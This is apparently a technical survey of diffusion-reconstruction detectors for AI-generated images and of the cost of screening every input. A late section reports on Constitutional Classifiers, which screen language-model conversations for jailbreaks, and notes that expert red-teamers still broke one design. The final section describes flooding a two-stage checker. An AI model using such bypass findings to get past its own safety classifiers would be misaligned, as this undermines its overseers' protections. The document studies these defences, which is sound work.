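A website can screen uploads for AI-generated images by rebuilding each one with a diffusion model and measuring the reconstruction error. A small error suggests that the image is AI-generated, because diffusion models rebuild diffusion-generated images more accurately than photographs. This is the reverse of OOD detection, where a large error is the warning sign.

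Any image a diffusion model generates lies within the range of images it can produce. A photograph usually lies slightly outside that range, so the model reconstructs it as the closest image it can produce. This can lead to two kinds of mistake. An image from a very different generator may also lie outside the range and be classified as real. A photograph with little detail, such as one of a clear sky, may have such a low reconstruction error that it is classified as generated.

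### DIRE

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, turned this idea into a detector that works as follows:

1. It runs DDIM in reverse for 20 steps, which turns the image into noise.
2. It runs DDIM forwards for 20 steps, which rebuilds the image.
3. It subtracts the rebuilt image from the original, pixel by pixel, and keeps the absolute values. This "error image" is the DIRE (diffusion reconstruction error).
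4. A ResNet-50 classifier labels the error image as real or generated. It learned from the error images of 40,000 photographs of bedrooms and 40,000 generated bedrooms.

DIRE can't add random noise in step 1, as the OOD checks do, because the reconstruction would then differ somewhat from the input even if the input was generated. It therefore needs 20 evaluations to turn the image into noise and 20 to reconstruct it, and all 40 have to run in order.

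Wang and colleagues tested DIRE on bedroom images from eight diffusion models, only one of which had supplied training images. DIRE averaged 99.9% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for an ordinary classifier trained directly on the images. In a further test on five generators, DIRE was 100% accurate on three of them even with only five steps to invert each image and five to reconstruct it. On Stable Diffusion v1, accuracy rose from 87.5% with five steps to 99.7% with 20 and 99.9% with 50.

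Two of the results were odd. DIRE detected StyleGAN images with 99.9% accuracy, although StyleGAN is a GAN and there is no obvious reason for a diffusion model to rebuild its images well. Strong blur and heavy JPEG compression also didn't reduce DIRE's accuracy, although both change the fine detail that the error image is supposed to measure.

DIRE is also slow. *LaRE²* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2024) measured more than two seconds per image on a V100 GPU. *DistilDIRE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) counted at least 40 calls to the diffusion model and measured 6.98 seconds on an A10.

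### Three ways to cut the cost

| Detector | Diffusion passes per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| DIRE | 40, in sequence | over 2 s (V100), 6.98 s (A10) |
| LaRE² | 4, can run in parallel | about an eighth of DIRE's (V100) |
| DistilDIRE | 1 | 2.18 s (A10) |
| AEROBLADE | 0 | not published |

LaRE² replaces the full loop with the error of a single denoising step. It compresses the image with the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, adds noise ε at level t = 200, and uses the network to estimate that noise. The squared difference between the estimate and ε, averaged over four random draws, gives an error for each position in the compressed image. DOoD, the road-scene detector, makes a similar comparison. To check that one step is informative, Luo and colleagues ran it on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 generated images. The average error was higher for photographs at every noise level.

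LaRE² classifies an image using both the error map and features extracted from the image itself. It uses the error map to determine which positions and features get more weight.

Luo and colleagues tested LaRE² on GenImage, a benchmark with images from eight generators. They trained a separate detector on each generator's images and tested every detector on all eight. LaRE² had an average accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 67.2% for DIRE. Its accuracy was highest, at 86% to 87%, on the two versions of Stable Diffusion and on Wukong, a related model. It was only 66% to 67% on Midjourney and on ADM, which denoises pixels directly.

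Part of that weakness comes from the threshold. When Luo and colleagues trained LaRE² on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone, its accuracy on Midjourney images was 64.8% but its average precision was 98.2%. It scored nearly all the Midjourney images higher than the photographs, but most of those scores were below a threshold that suited Stable Diffusion.

DistilDIRE uses distillation to train a classifier that doesn't need the reconstruction loop. During training, a fixed "teacher" network turns each DIRE error image into features. The "student" network receives only the original image and one noise estimate from the diffusion model, and learns both to produce the same features and to label the image. The operator needs the 40-pass error images only for training.

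DistilDIRE's student model does about 97% less arithmetic per image than DIRE, but takes only 69% less time. An ordinary classifier that does almost no arithmetic took 1.69 seconds in the same test, so most of DistilDIRE's 2.18 seconds must be overhead, such as loading the image. If that overhead is the same for every detector, DistilDIRE is about 11 times as fast as DIRE once it is excluded. DistilDIRE still needs a lot of memory, however, because it has to hold the whole diffusion model.

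DistilDIRE's accuracy depended heavily on the training images. After training on pictures of everyday objects, it scored 99.0% on Stable Diffusion v1 images of similar objects. On faces, it scored 77.3% for Stable Diffusion v2 and 85.5% for Midjourney, while DIRE scored 50.0% on both. After training on faces, it was nearly perfect on those two generators but fell to 50.2% on the everyday objects.

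### Using only the autoencoder

Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, removed the denoising altogether. Latent diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, generate a small compressed image and then use a decoder to expand it to full size. AEROBLADE passes an image through the model's encoder E and decoder D and measures the LPIPS distance between input and output:

error = LPIPS(x, D(E(x)))

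Stable Diffusion compresses a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels from 196,608 numbers to 4,096, and a photograph loses some detail in the process. The decoder produced a generated image from just 4,096 numbers, so that many are enough to describe it, and the encoder only has to recover them.

AEROBLADE needs no training. To cover several generators, it reconstructs each image with the autoencoders of three models (Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 and Kandinsky 2.1) and keeps the smallest error. Ricker and colleagues tested it on images from seven generators and measured a mean average precision of 0.992. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of photographs, it detected at least 96% of the images from each generator.

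Detection depends heavily on which autoencoder reconstructs the image. Average precision on Stable Diffusion 1.1 images was 0.992 with the matching autoencoder, 0.716 with Stable Diffusion 2's and 0.543 with Kandinsky's, where guessing would give 0.5. Midjourney's autoencoder is secret, but Stable Diffusion 2's worked almost perfectly on Midjourney images, so the two are probably similar. An operator can't assume that a public autoencoder will work this well for every closed model.

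As with DDPM-OOD, the distance measure was crucial. Replacing LPIPS with plain squared error lowered average precision on Stable Diffusion 1.1 images from 0.959 to 0.534.

### Where DIRE's accuracy came from

Ricker and colleagues also ran DIRE's published classifier on their seven sets of images. Its average precision was between 0.46 and 0.51, no better than guessing, and it labelled almost every image as generated, including the photographs.

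They traced the problem to how DIRE's developers had stored the error images, using JPEG for those of photographs and PNG for those of generated images. JPEG discards some detail and leaves faint traces, while PNG preserves every pixel exactly. The photographs had come as JPEGs, and the program apparently saved each error image in its source's format.

Two experiments tested this explanation. In the first, Ricker and colleagues ran the published classifiers on the original test data and reproduced accuracies of 99.6% to 100%. They then converted the PNG error images to JPEG, at the same quality as the others, and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell to 50% because the classifiers now labelled nearly every image as real.

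For the second experiment, Ricker and colleagues took 1,000 error images, all of generated bedrooms, and labelled half of them "real". With every file in PNG format, accuracy against these made-up labels was about 50%, the level expected by chance. When they converted the "real" half to JPEG, accuracy rose to between 99.7% and 99.9%.

The classifiers had learned to recognise a file format. This would explain DIRE's success with StyleGAN, whose images were presumably saved as PNGs too. It may also explain why compression and blur didn't impair detection, since they altered the input image but probably not the format of the saved error image. The comparison of step counts isn't reliable either, so it doesn't show how many steps DIRE needs.

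DistilDIRE may have the same problem, because Lim and colleagues trained it on images from the same collection. They don't report a test with all files in one format.

### Was the reconstruction doing the work?

The file-format problem shows that the published classifiers were faulty, but reconstruction error could still be a good signal. After the conversion to JPEG, the classifiers' average precision was between 0.52 and 0.67, so they may have detected a little of that signal.

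Ricker and colleagues tested the value of denoising more directly. They added DDIM inversion and denoising between the encoder and decoder of AEROBLADE's autoencoder, up to the full 50 steps. One or two steps made almost no difference to average precision, and more steps clearly lowered it. The test favoured denoising, because it used the same diffusion network that had generated the images.

Luo and colleagues' results also suggest that the error contributes less than the image. They trained several classifiers on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images and averaged their accuracy over all eight generators:

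| Input to the classifier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error map only | 66.2% |
| Image only | 73.1% |
| Both, simply joined | 76.8% |
| Both, with the error map guiding the image features | 84.5% |

An ordinary classifier without a diffusion model did better than one given only the reconstruction error. But the error map added 11.4 points when the classifier used it to analyze the image, a substantial gain for four passes.

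These figures may be unreliable because GenImage has the same flaw as DIRE's data: its photographs are JPEGs and its generated images are PNGs. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compresses all the generated images before testing, which is now common practice. Luo and colleagues don't mention doing this. They shrank the images first, which probably weakened the compression traces but may not have removed them.

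The 40-pass loop was almost certainly not the source of the accuracy it is known for. An error measurement that needs little compute can still help a classifier, and the autoencoder alone can be enough for detection when it matches the generator.

### Newer generators

Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *FIRE* that DIRE and AEROBLADE were both at least 98% accurate on average on DIRE's benchmark. On images from five newer sources, including DALL-E 3, Kandinsky 3 and SDXL, their average AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.53. Chu and colleagues' detector, FIRE, also skips denoising. It passes the image through an autoencoder twice, once unchanged and once with its medium-scale detail removed, and a classifier compares the two errors. Its average AUROC was 0.72 or 0.78, depending on the training images.

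Their result for AEROBLADE may understate its performance, because they shrank every image to 256 pixels on its shorter side, which destroys much of the detail AEROBLADE relies on. Their table also gives AEROBLADE an AUROC of 0.556 on DALL-E 3 images in one set of runs and 0.512 in another. The stated difference between the two sets was the training data, but AEROBLADE has no training, so something else must have changed.

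In *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept images at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and got a very different result. AEROBLADE was 99.4% accurate on DALL-E 3 and 91% to 94% accurate on two versions of Midjourney. It was 47.8% accurate on SDXL, perhaps because SDXL has its own autoencoder. Its average accuracy over 11 sets of images was 83.5%.

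Yao and colleagues also retrained DIRE, using 2,000 photographs and 2,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3. It was 98.3% accurate on that generator and 76.4% accurate on average. That average is well above chance, so a detector trained on one generator's reconstruction errors probably works to some extent on others, although Yao and colleagues don't say in which format they stored the error images.

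### Compressed and resized images

Uploaded images have often been compressed and resized several times. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, measured how this affects a detector built like AEROBLADE but with a single autoencoder. They used 1,500 GenImage images from seven generators and photographs. The table shows the detector's AUROC.

| Compression | Images resized to 512 pixels | Images at original size |
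|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.825 | 0.785 |
| JPEG quality 70 | 0.794 | 0.725 |
| JPEG quality 50 | 0.776 | 0.694 |

The changes were much larger for single generators than on average. Without added compression, keeping the original size instead of resizing raised the AUROC for Midjourney from 0.834 to 0.989 and lowered it for BigGAN, an older GAN, from 0.911 to 0.528. An operator who picks one policy for all uploads will therefore improve detection of some generators and worsen detection of others.

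Zhou and Wang's results also cast some doubt on the explanation for AEROBLADE. The AUROC was 0.807 for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose autoencoder belongs to the same family as the detector's, and 0.983 for images from GLIDE, which denoises pixels and has no such autoencoder. If the explanation were right, the Stable Diffusion 1.5 images should be the easiest to detect. Perhaps GLIDE's images contain less fine detail, which would make them easy for any autoencoder to rebuild.

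Changing the test procedure can even make compression appear to improve detection. With a different network inside LPIPS, the AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.762 after the strongest compression. About half of that rise disappeared when Zhou and Wang first saved all the images in the same format, and the rest came almost entirely from BigGAN images.

Other common edits reduce accuracy more. In Yao and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 3, AEROBLADE's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 77.1% with light JPEG compression, 67.3% with a change in brightness and 49.7% with rotation. The retrained DIRE stayed above 95% throughout, but it had been trained on images from this generator.

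### Detectors without reconstruction

Yao and colleagues compared these methods with detectors that never rebuild the image. The table shows average accuracy on the 11 high-resolution sets and on two sets from the AIGI-Now benchmark, which covers recent commercial generators such as GPT-4o and Nano Banana. The fakes in the "pixel" set keep the content of real images but have passed through an autoencoder. Those in the "content" set show implausible things, and heavy processing has removed most of their low-level traces.

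| Detector | High-resolution sets | AIGI-Now, pixel | AIGI-Now, content |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE, retrained | 76.4% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| AEROBLADE | 83.5% | 62.5% | 61.6% |
| NPR | 62.1% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| UnivFD | 86.6% | 87.8% | 96.9% |
| LHSDet | 96.4% | 94.3% | 98.1% |

Skipping reconstruction does not by itself make a detector more accurate. NPR, which looks for irregularities between neighbouring pixels, did worse than DIRE on all three. UnivFD was 10 to 16 points more accurate than DIRE because it uses CLIP, a large encoder trained on images paired with text. It passes the image through CLIP once and compares the result with stored examples of real and generated images, much as PGR-MOOD compares a molecule with its prototypes. One encoder pass should take far less time than DIRE's 40 diffusion passes.

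AEROBLADE's result on the pixel set is surprising because an autoencoder produced those fakes. AEROBLADE may have used a different autoencoder to reconstruct them. Yao and colleagues also resized the images to 512 pixels, which may have affected the result.

LHSDet, their own detector, is the most accurate but slow. It combines an image encoder with a language model and a written description of the image. Writing the description takes 2.37 seconds and the rest takes 0.17 seconds. The total is about the same as LaRE²'s developers measured for DIRE, though on larger images and a faster GPU. Omitting the description removes 93% of the time and lowers accuracy on the high-resolution sets only from 96.4% to 94.3%, which looks like a good trade.

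Reconstruction is also used to train detectors. *Where Detectors Fail* includes two detectors, B-Free and DDA, that were trained on photographs and copies of them rebuilt with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The developers rebuild the photographs once for training, and the finished detector doesn't have to rebuild each upload.

Even so, most detectors of every kind fail on images from the newest generators. *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 existing detectors on images from seven recent models, including FLUX.2, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2. Several that had scored 91% to 96% on GenImage fell to between 52% and 79%. The detectors tended to classify images as real. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (Thakur, Li and Stamp, 2026) found the same pattern in five classifiers trained on art from older diffusion models. They misclassified many Stable Diffusion 3.5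 images as human work but rarely made the opposite error. The classifier built on CLIP did best.

Photographs with one altered object are harder still to detect. On these, the detectors that had done well on GenImage scored between 43% and 67% in Jiang and colleagues' tests. An autoencoder could help here because it gives an error for every part of the picture rather than a single yes-or-no answer. In Ricker and colleagues' examples, the areas that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had filled in had visibly lower error than the rest of the photograph. They didn't measure how often this works, and it would probably need an autoencoder similar to the one used to make the edit.

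## Running a check on every input: delay, hardware and volume

A website that screens uploads has to check every one, although nearly all are harmless. The operator has to plan for the delay on each upload and the number of processors needed to check them all. A change that reduces one can increase the other.

### The costs side by side

The table sets slow reconstruction checks beside faster ones. A dash in the last column marks a method in its original, slow form.

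| Check | What it checks | Evaluations | Longest chain | Reported time and hardware | What it gives up to save time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | Small photographs | 10,000 | 1,000 | 190.85 s, A100 | – |
| DDPM-OOD, reduced | Small photographs | 350 | up to 100 | 3.62 s, A100 | About 3 points of AUROC |
| DUO | Small photographs | 197 | 1 | 0.28 s, A100 | A sharp reconstruction |
| DiffPath | Small photographs | 10 | 10 | 2.5 s for 256 images, A5000 | Any reconstruction to look at |
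| SCOPED | Small photographs | 2, plus 2 Jacobian-vector products | 1 | No figure | Accuracy on similar-looking photographs |
| Feature reconstruction | Photographs | about 10, in a small network | about 10 | 1 ms, in large batches | The position of things in the image |
| PGR-MOOD | Molecules | 0 | 0 | No figure, TITAN RTX | A reference that adapts to each molecule |
| FirstDiff, one step | Sensor readings | 1 | 1 | 1.25 ms, RTX 4090 | Accuracy on one dataset of five |
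| AnoF-Diff, parallel | Forces on a robot arm | 10 | 1 | 2.3 ms, RTX 4090 | Up to 2.7 points of AUROC, on two tasks of four |
| DiffPure | Altered photographs | 100 | 100 | 10.56 s, V100 | – |
| ADBM, one step | Altered photographs | 1 | 1 | 0.06 s, RTX 3090 | 2 points of robust accuracy, compared with five steps |
| DIRE | Uploaded images | 40 | 40 | Over 2 s, V100; 6.98 s, A10 | – |
| LaRE² | Uploaded images | 4 | 1 | An eighth of DIRE's, V100 | A full reconstruction |
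| DistilDIRE | Uploaded images | 1 | 1 | 2.18 s, A10 | Accuracy on kinds of image missing from its training |
| AEROBLADE | Uploaded images | 0 | 0 | No figure | Detection of generators with an unfamiliar autoencoder |

Different groups measured these times on different GPUs and with different image sizes, so only large differences between them are informative. Most of the faster methods kept all or nearly all of their average accuracy. They more often lost abilities that this average doesn't measure, such as showing where a fault is or handling a new kind of input.

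The accuracy lost by shortening the chain also depends on the data. On CIFAR-10 photographs, DiffPure lost little or no accuracy when it switched to DDIM and took fewer steps. On video, however, *VideoPure* (2025) reports that switching to DDIM cut DiffPure's time from 37.8 to 3.0 seconds on an RTX 3090 but lowered its average defence performance from 70.6% to 49.8%. The paper's own method took 8.5 seconds and reached 82.3%. An operator therefore has to test a faster sampler on the data it will process.

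### How many processors a stream needs

The number of processors depends on how fast inputs arrive and how much work each one takes:

processors = inputs per second × processor-seconds per input ÷ utilisation

A million images a day is 11.6 a second. At two seconds per image, roughly what DIRE takes on a V100, checking them all would need about 23 processors at full utilisation, meaning that they work all the time. A hundred million images a day would need about 2,315.

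These figures assume a utilisation of 100%, which is impossible in practice because uploads arrive irregularly. Suppose a single processor takes exactly s seconds per image and images arrive at random. With a utilisation of ρ, the average wait before processing starts is

wait = ρ × s / (2 × (1 − ρ))

With s = 2, images wait 1 second on average at 50% utilisation, 9 seconds at 90% and 19 seconds at 95%. The wait is much shorter when many processors share one queue, but busy hours still require spare capacity. At 60% utilisation, the two sites would need 39 and 3,858 processors.

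The number of GPUs needed depends far more on the method than on utilisation. At full utilisation and with the published times, a million images a day would take about 2,200 A100s with LMD, 122 V100s with DiffPure and less than one RTX 3090 with one-step ADBM. *ZeroPur* (2024) cites 156 seconds per ImageNet image on an RTX 4090 for MimicDiffusion, an earlier diffusion purifier, which would take about 1,800 GPUs at the same volume. ZeroPur's own purifier, which doesn't use diffusion, handles 2.04 ImageNet images a second on an RTX A6000, so six GPUs would be enough.

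Single-image times can greatly overstate how many GPUs are needed, because one small image leaves much of a GPU idle. In measurements by Lim and colleagues, DIRE took 149.6 trillion operations and 6.98 seconds per image, or about 21 trillion operations a second. DistilDIRE took 5.0 trillion operations and 2.18 seconds, or only 2.3 trillion a second on the same type of GPU. If batching brought DistilDIRE up to DIRE's rate, each image would take 0.23 seconds of GPU time, and a million images a day would need three GPUs instead of 25.

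DDPM-OOD shows a similar gap. It took 3.62 seconds per image when processing one at a time, so checking a million images a day would require 42 GPUs. In the batched tests by Yang and colleagues, it processed 11.4 images a second, so a single GPU could almost handle that volume. The two set-ups probably differed in other ways, but batching likely explains much of the difference.

Batching adds delay because the first image has to wait for the batch to fill. A batch of 256 takes 22 seconds to fill at a million images a day and 0.2 seconds at a hundred million. Large sites can therefore use their GPUs efficiently with little added delay, but small sites have to accept either slower answers or underused GPUs.

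### Shortening the wait for one input

More processors let a site check more images at once, but they don't make any single check faster. DIRE's 40 passes run one after another, so each image takes two seconds on a V100 whether the site has 23 V100s or 2,315.

Parallel-in-time samplers get around this by spreading a single chain over several processors. The version by Shih and colleagues uses Picard iteration, an old technique for solving differential equations. Write y_0 for the noisy starting point, y_j for the result after j denoising steps, and f(y_i) for the change that the next step makes to y_i. The ordinary method computes y_1, then y_2 and so on. Picard iteration begins with a guess for every y at once and improves all the guesses together:

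new y_j = y_0 + f(y_0) + f(y_1) + … + f(y_{j−1})

The right-hand side uses only the old guesses, so the network can evaluate every f at the same time. Adding up the results takes almost no computation.

A small example shows how the guesses in Picard iteration converge. Suppose each step adds a quarter of the current value, and the chain starts at 1. Four ordinary steps give 1.25, 1.5625, 1.953 and 2.441. If Picard iteration starts by guessing 1 everywhere, its first round gives 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2, and its second gives 1.25, 1.5625, 1.9375 and 2.375. After the third round the last value is 2.4375, within 0.2% of the right answer. This takes three rounds instead of four steps, but each round uses four evaluations, so the total is 12 instead of four.

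Each round makes at least one more value exactly right, so the method never needs more rounds than there are steps, and for long chains it usually needs far fewer. A thousand noisy images may not fit in a GPU's memory, so Shih and colleagues work on a window of neighbouring steps and move it forward as the earliest ones settle. They also draw all the random noise in advance, because the guesses couldn't settle if the noise changed every round.

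The method made sampling two to four times as fast in their tests. A diffusion model that controls a robot took 0.2 seconds instead of 0.74 to plan the next actions in 100 sampling steps. The method also sped up chains that DDIM had already cut to 50 steps.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, describes parallel sampling as trading computing resources for speed. On Stable Diffusion, the parallel version of a sampling chain that took 50 seconds used 2.5 times as many evaluations. Checking a million images a day would require about 580 A100s with the ordinary sampler, and about 1,450 with the parallel one if the time per evaluation stayed the same.

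The theory suggests that larger images might benefit more from parallel sampling. *Accelerating Diffusion Models with Parallel Sampling* (2024) cites a result for a related sampling method, Langevin Monte Carlo. The number of sequential steps normally grows in proportion to d, the number of values in the data, but the number of parallel rounds grows only with a power of log d. A 256 by 256 pixel image has 64 times as many values as a 32 by 32 one, but its log d is only 1.5 times as large. However, the result assumes a well-behaved distribution with a single peak, which a varied collection of photographs doesn't have.

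*Accelerating Discrete Diffusion Models with Parallel-In-Time Sampling* (2026) describes two newer variants meant to reduce the wasted work. One makes a rough sample and then refines it in parallel, and the other trains the network to predict where the Picard rounds will end.

For most checks, skipping steps is better than parallel sampling. Skipping steps cut AnoF-Diff's delay by a factor of 84 and also reduced its computation, and a check with only one sequential step has nothing left to run in parallel. Parallel sampling makes more sense when an operator has idle GPUs and occasionally wants a full reconstruction quickly, for example after an alarm.

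### How much delay is acceptable

Graham and colleagues do not say how many seconds a check may take in a self-driving car, but the distance the car travels in that time gives some idea. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres a second, so it would travel 100 metres during the 3.62 seconds of a reduced DDPM-OOD check and 1.7 metres during the 0.06 seconds of one-step ADBM. It travels 0.9 metres between two frames of a camera that records 30 frames a second.

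The check can use only part of the time available for a response, because a brake or a robot arm needs some of that time to move. Khalili and colleagues timed the classification of each image on a small Jetson board and deliberately left out delays in the sensor, network connection and actuators. Other published times usually cover the check alone too.

A hospital has an easier problem because it has few inputs. If it performs 200 scans a day and each check takes five minutes, one GPU can run all the checks in about 17 hours a day, although five minutes is a long delay for each scan.

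In drug screening, nobody is waiting for any particular molecule, so only the total computing time matters, and a long chain of sequential steps is not a problem in itself. At one second each, a million molecules would take one processor 11.6 days, or 100 processors less than three hours.

Uploads to a website fall somewhere in between, and the acceptable delay is partly the site's choice. The site can hold each image until the check finishes, but users will notice a delay of several seconds. It can also publish images immediately and remove any that fail the check. Users then don't notice the delay, but some people will see bad images before they are removed.

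### Screening in two stages

If most inputs are harmless, a quick check can examine all of them and send only the suspicious ones to a slow check. Let c1 be the time for the first check, c2 the time for the second and p the share of inputs that go on to the second. The average cost is

average cost = c1 + p × c2

With c1 = 0.01 seconds, p = 5% and c2 = 2 seconds, the average is 0.01 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.11 seconds per image. A hundred million images a day would then need about 127 processors instead of 2,315.

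In this example the second stage accounts for 91% of the work, so a faster first stage would save at most 9%, while halving p would save 45%.

But inputs that the first stage misses never reach the second. If the first stage sends on 90% of bad inputs and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%. A perfect second stage would raise that only to 90%. If the operator lowers the first threshold so that 98% of bad inputs reach the second stage, the system catches 93%. If p rises to 20% as a result, the average time increases from 0.11 to 0.41 seconds.

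The two stages should also detect the same kinds of problem. If the first measures only brightness and sharpness, it will rarely send a clear photograph of the wrong object to the diffusion model.

Running a fast check before the slow one doesn't shorten the longest wait. In the example, 95% of inputs get an answer in 0.01 seconds and the rest wait 2.01 seconds, slightly longer than with the slow check alone. This is fine for a website, but in a car the suspicious inputs, which wait longest, are the ones that most need a quick answer. The car could start braking after the first stage and use the second to decide whether to keep braking.

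### What screening adds to a deployed language model

Detailed measurements of overhead on live traffic are available for a different kind of check, the classifiers that screen conversations with language models. Anthropic developed its Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful information, such as information about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first system added 23.7% to the computation of the model it guarded. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

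*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. The table shows each design's computation relative to the first design, and the serious vulnerabilities that paid testers found.

| Design | Relative computation | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
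| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The third design fits the formula for two stages. Its first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the larger classifier's. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues report. Part of the saving in the table comes from an earlier update to the larger classifier, which cut its compute to a third.

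The first stage used most of the compute, so the fourth design replaces it with a linear probe, a weighted sum of internal activations that the language model computes anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token (a short piece of text) on a mid-sized open model. A separate small classifier would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In a test on live traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges on to the next stage.

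Cunningham and colleagues also reuse the score from the first-stage probe in the final decision, weighting it at 55% and the larger classifier's score at 45%. The combination did better than either alone because the two make fairly different mistakes. A diffusion check could likewise reuse the score from its quick first stage without extra computation.

The fourth design was no less secure than the designs that used more compute. Its lower rate of vulnerabilities is only weak evidence that it was better, because attackers succeeded once in about 198,000 attempts, compared with twice in 226,000 for the second design. Cunningham and colleagues had set the third design's first-stage threshold to catch the vast majority of known attacks. Expert testers outside the paid programme still found prompts that broke this design across many questions, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

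The 3.5% is a share of the earlier classifiers' computation, not the language model's. If the earlier classifiers added about 23.7% to the model's computation, the newest would add less than 1%. This is a rough estimate because the systems guarded different models.

By comparison, Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure at t = 100 took about 190 times as long as the image classifier alone, an overhead of roughly 19,000%. The overhead is high partly because the method is slow and partly because an image classifier is much smaller than a diffusion network. A language model, by contrast, is much larger than a separate classifier that checks its inputs. A check that took 0.06 seconds would add only 3% to the running time of a model that took two seconds per image.

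The probe also suggests that a first stage could need less compute if it used activations that the main model computes anyway, as the road-scene detector DOoD already does. But such a check has to wait for the main model.

### False alarms when bad inputs are rare

Even an accurate check raises mostly false alarms if bad inputs are rare. Suppose users upload a million images a day, 1,000 of them bad, and the check flags 95% of the bad images and 5% of the good ones. It then flags 950 bad images and 49,950 good ones, so fewer than one in 50 alarms is real.

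If the scores of good and bad images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of bad images and flags 5% of good ones by mistake has an AUROC of 0.99, which is better than most of the image detectors achieve. Reducing that 5% to 0.05% while still catching 95% of bad images would require an AUROC of about 0.9998, and about a third of the alarms would still be false.

If people review the alarms, their time can cost more than the computing. At 30 seconds per image, reviewing 50,900 alarms takes 424 hours, or 53 eight-hour shifts, every day. Running the two-second check on all the images takes only 23 processors.

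A second automatic check can remove many of the false alarms before a person sees them. About 1.9% of the images that the first stage flags are bad, compared with 0.1% of all images. If a second check has the same accuracy and makes independent mistakes, it leaves about 900 real alarms and 2,500 false ones. The real result would probably be worse, because an unusual but harmless photograph is likely to have a high anomaly score in both checks, especially if both learned from the same normal images.

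Because bad inputs are rare, the computing time spent on the second stage also depends mostly on false alarms. In this example, 98% of the images that reach the second stage are good, so p is almost the same as the first stage's false-alarm rate. That rate can change without warning. If a new phone camera or a change in resizing made every normal image look unusual, p could rise from 5% to nearly 100%. The average computing time per image would then rise from 0.11 to about 2 seconds, and a system built for the old rate would have an eighteenth of the capacity it needed.

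### Flooding the slow stage

An attacker could cause the same overload on purpose. The two-stage example uses 110,000 processor-seconds a day to check a million images. Uploading another 50,000 images that all trigger the first stage would add 100,500 processor-seconds, nearly doubling the work with only 5% more traffic.

Random noise, or any picture unlike the training data, should reach the second stage, so an attacker doesn't need carefully designed images. These inputs can take almost no effort to make, while each one takes the operator two seconds to process. Running the slow check on every image would avoid this imbalance, but every image would then need the longer processing time from the start.

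The operator has to decide in advance what happens when the queue for the second stage is full. If the system lets waiting images through, an attacker can flood the queue and then get a harmful image through unchecked. If it blocks them, the attacker can use the same flood to block other people's harmless images that the first stage has flagged. Holding flagged images until the queue clears is safer for a website, but a car or a robot can't wait and needs a safe fallback, such as slowing down.

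Limiting the number of slow checks per account would make flooding harder, but an attacker can open many accounts. Storing each image's result stops exact copies from using the second stage again, but changing one pixel gets around this. Making the second stage faster is a more reliable protection. If it took 0.06 seconds instead of two, the 50,000 hostile images would add 3,500 processor-seconds a day, or about an hour on one GPU.
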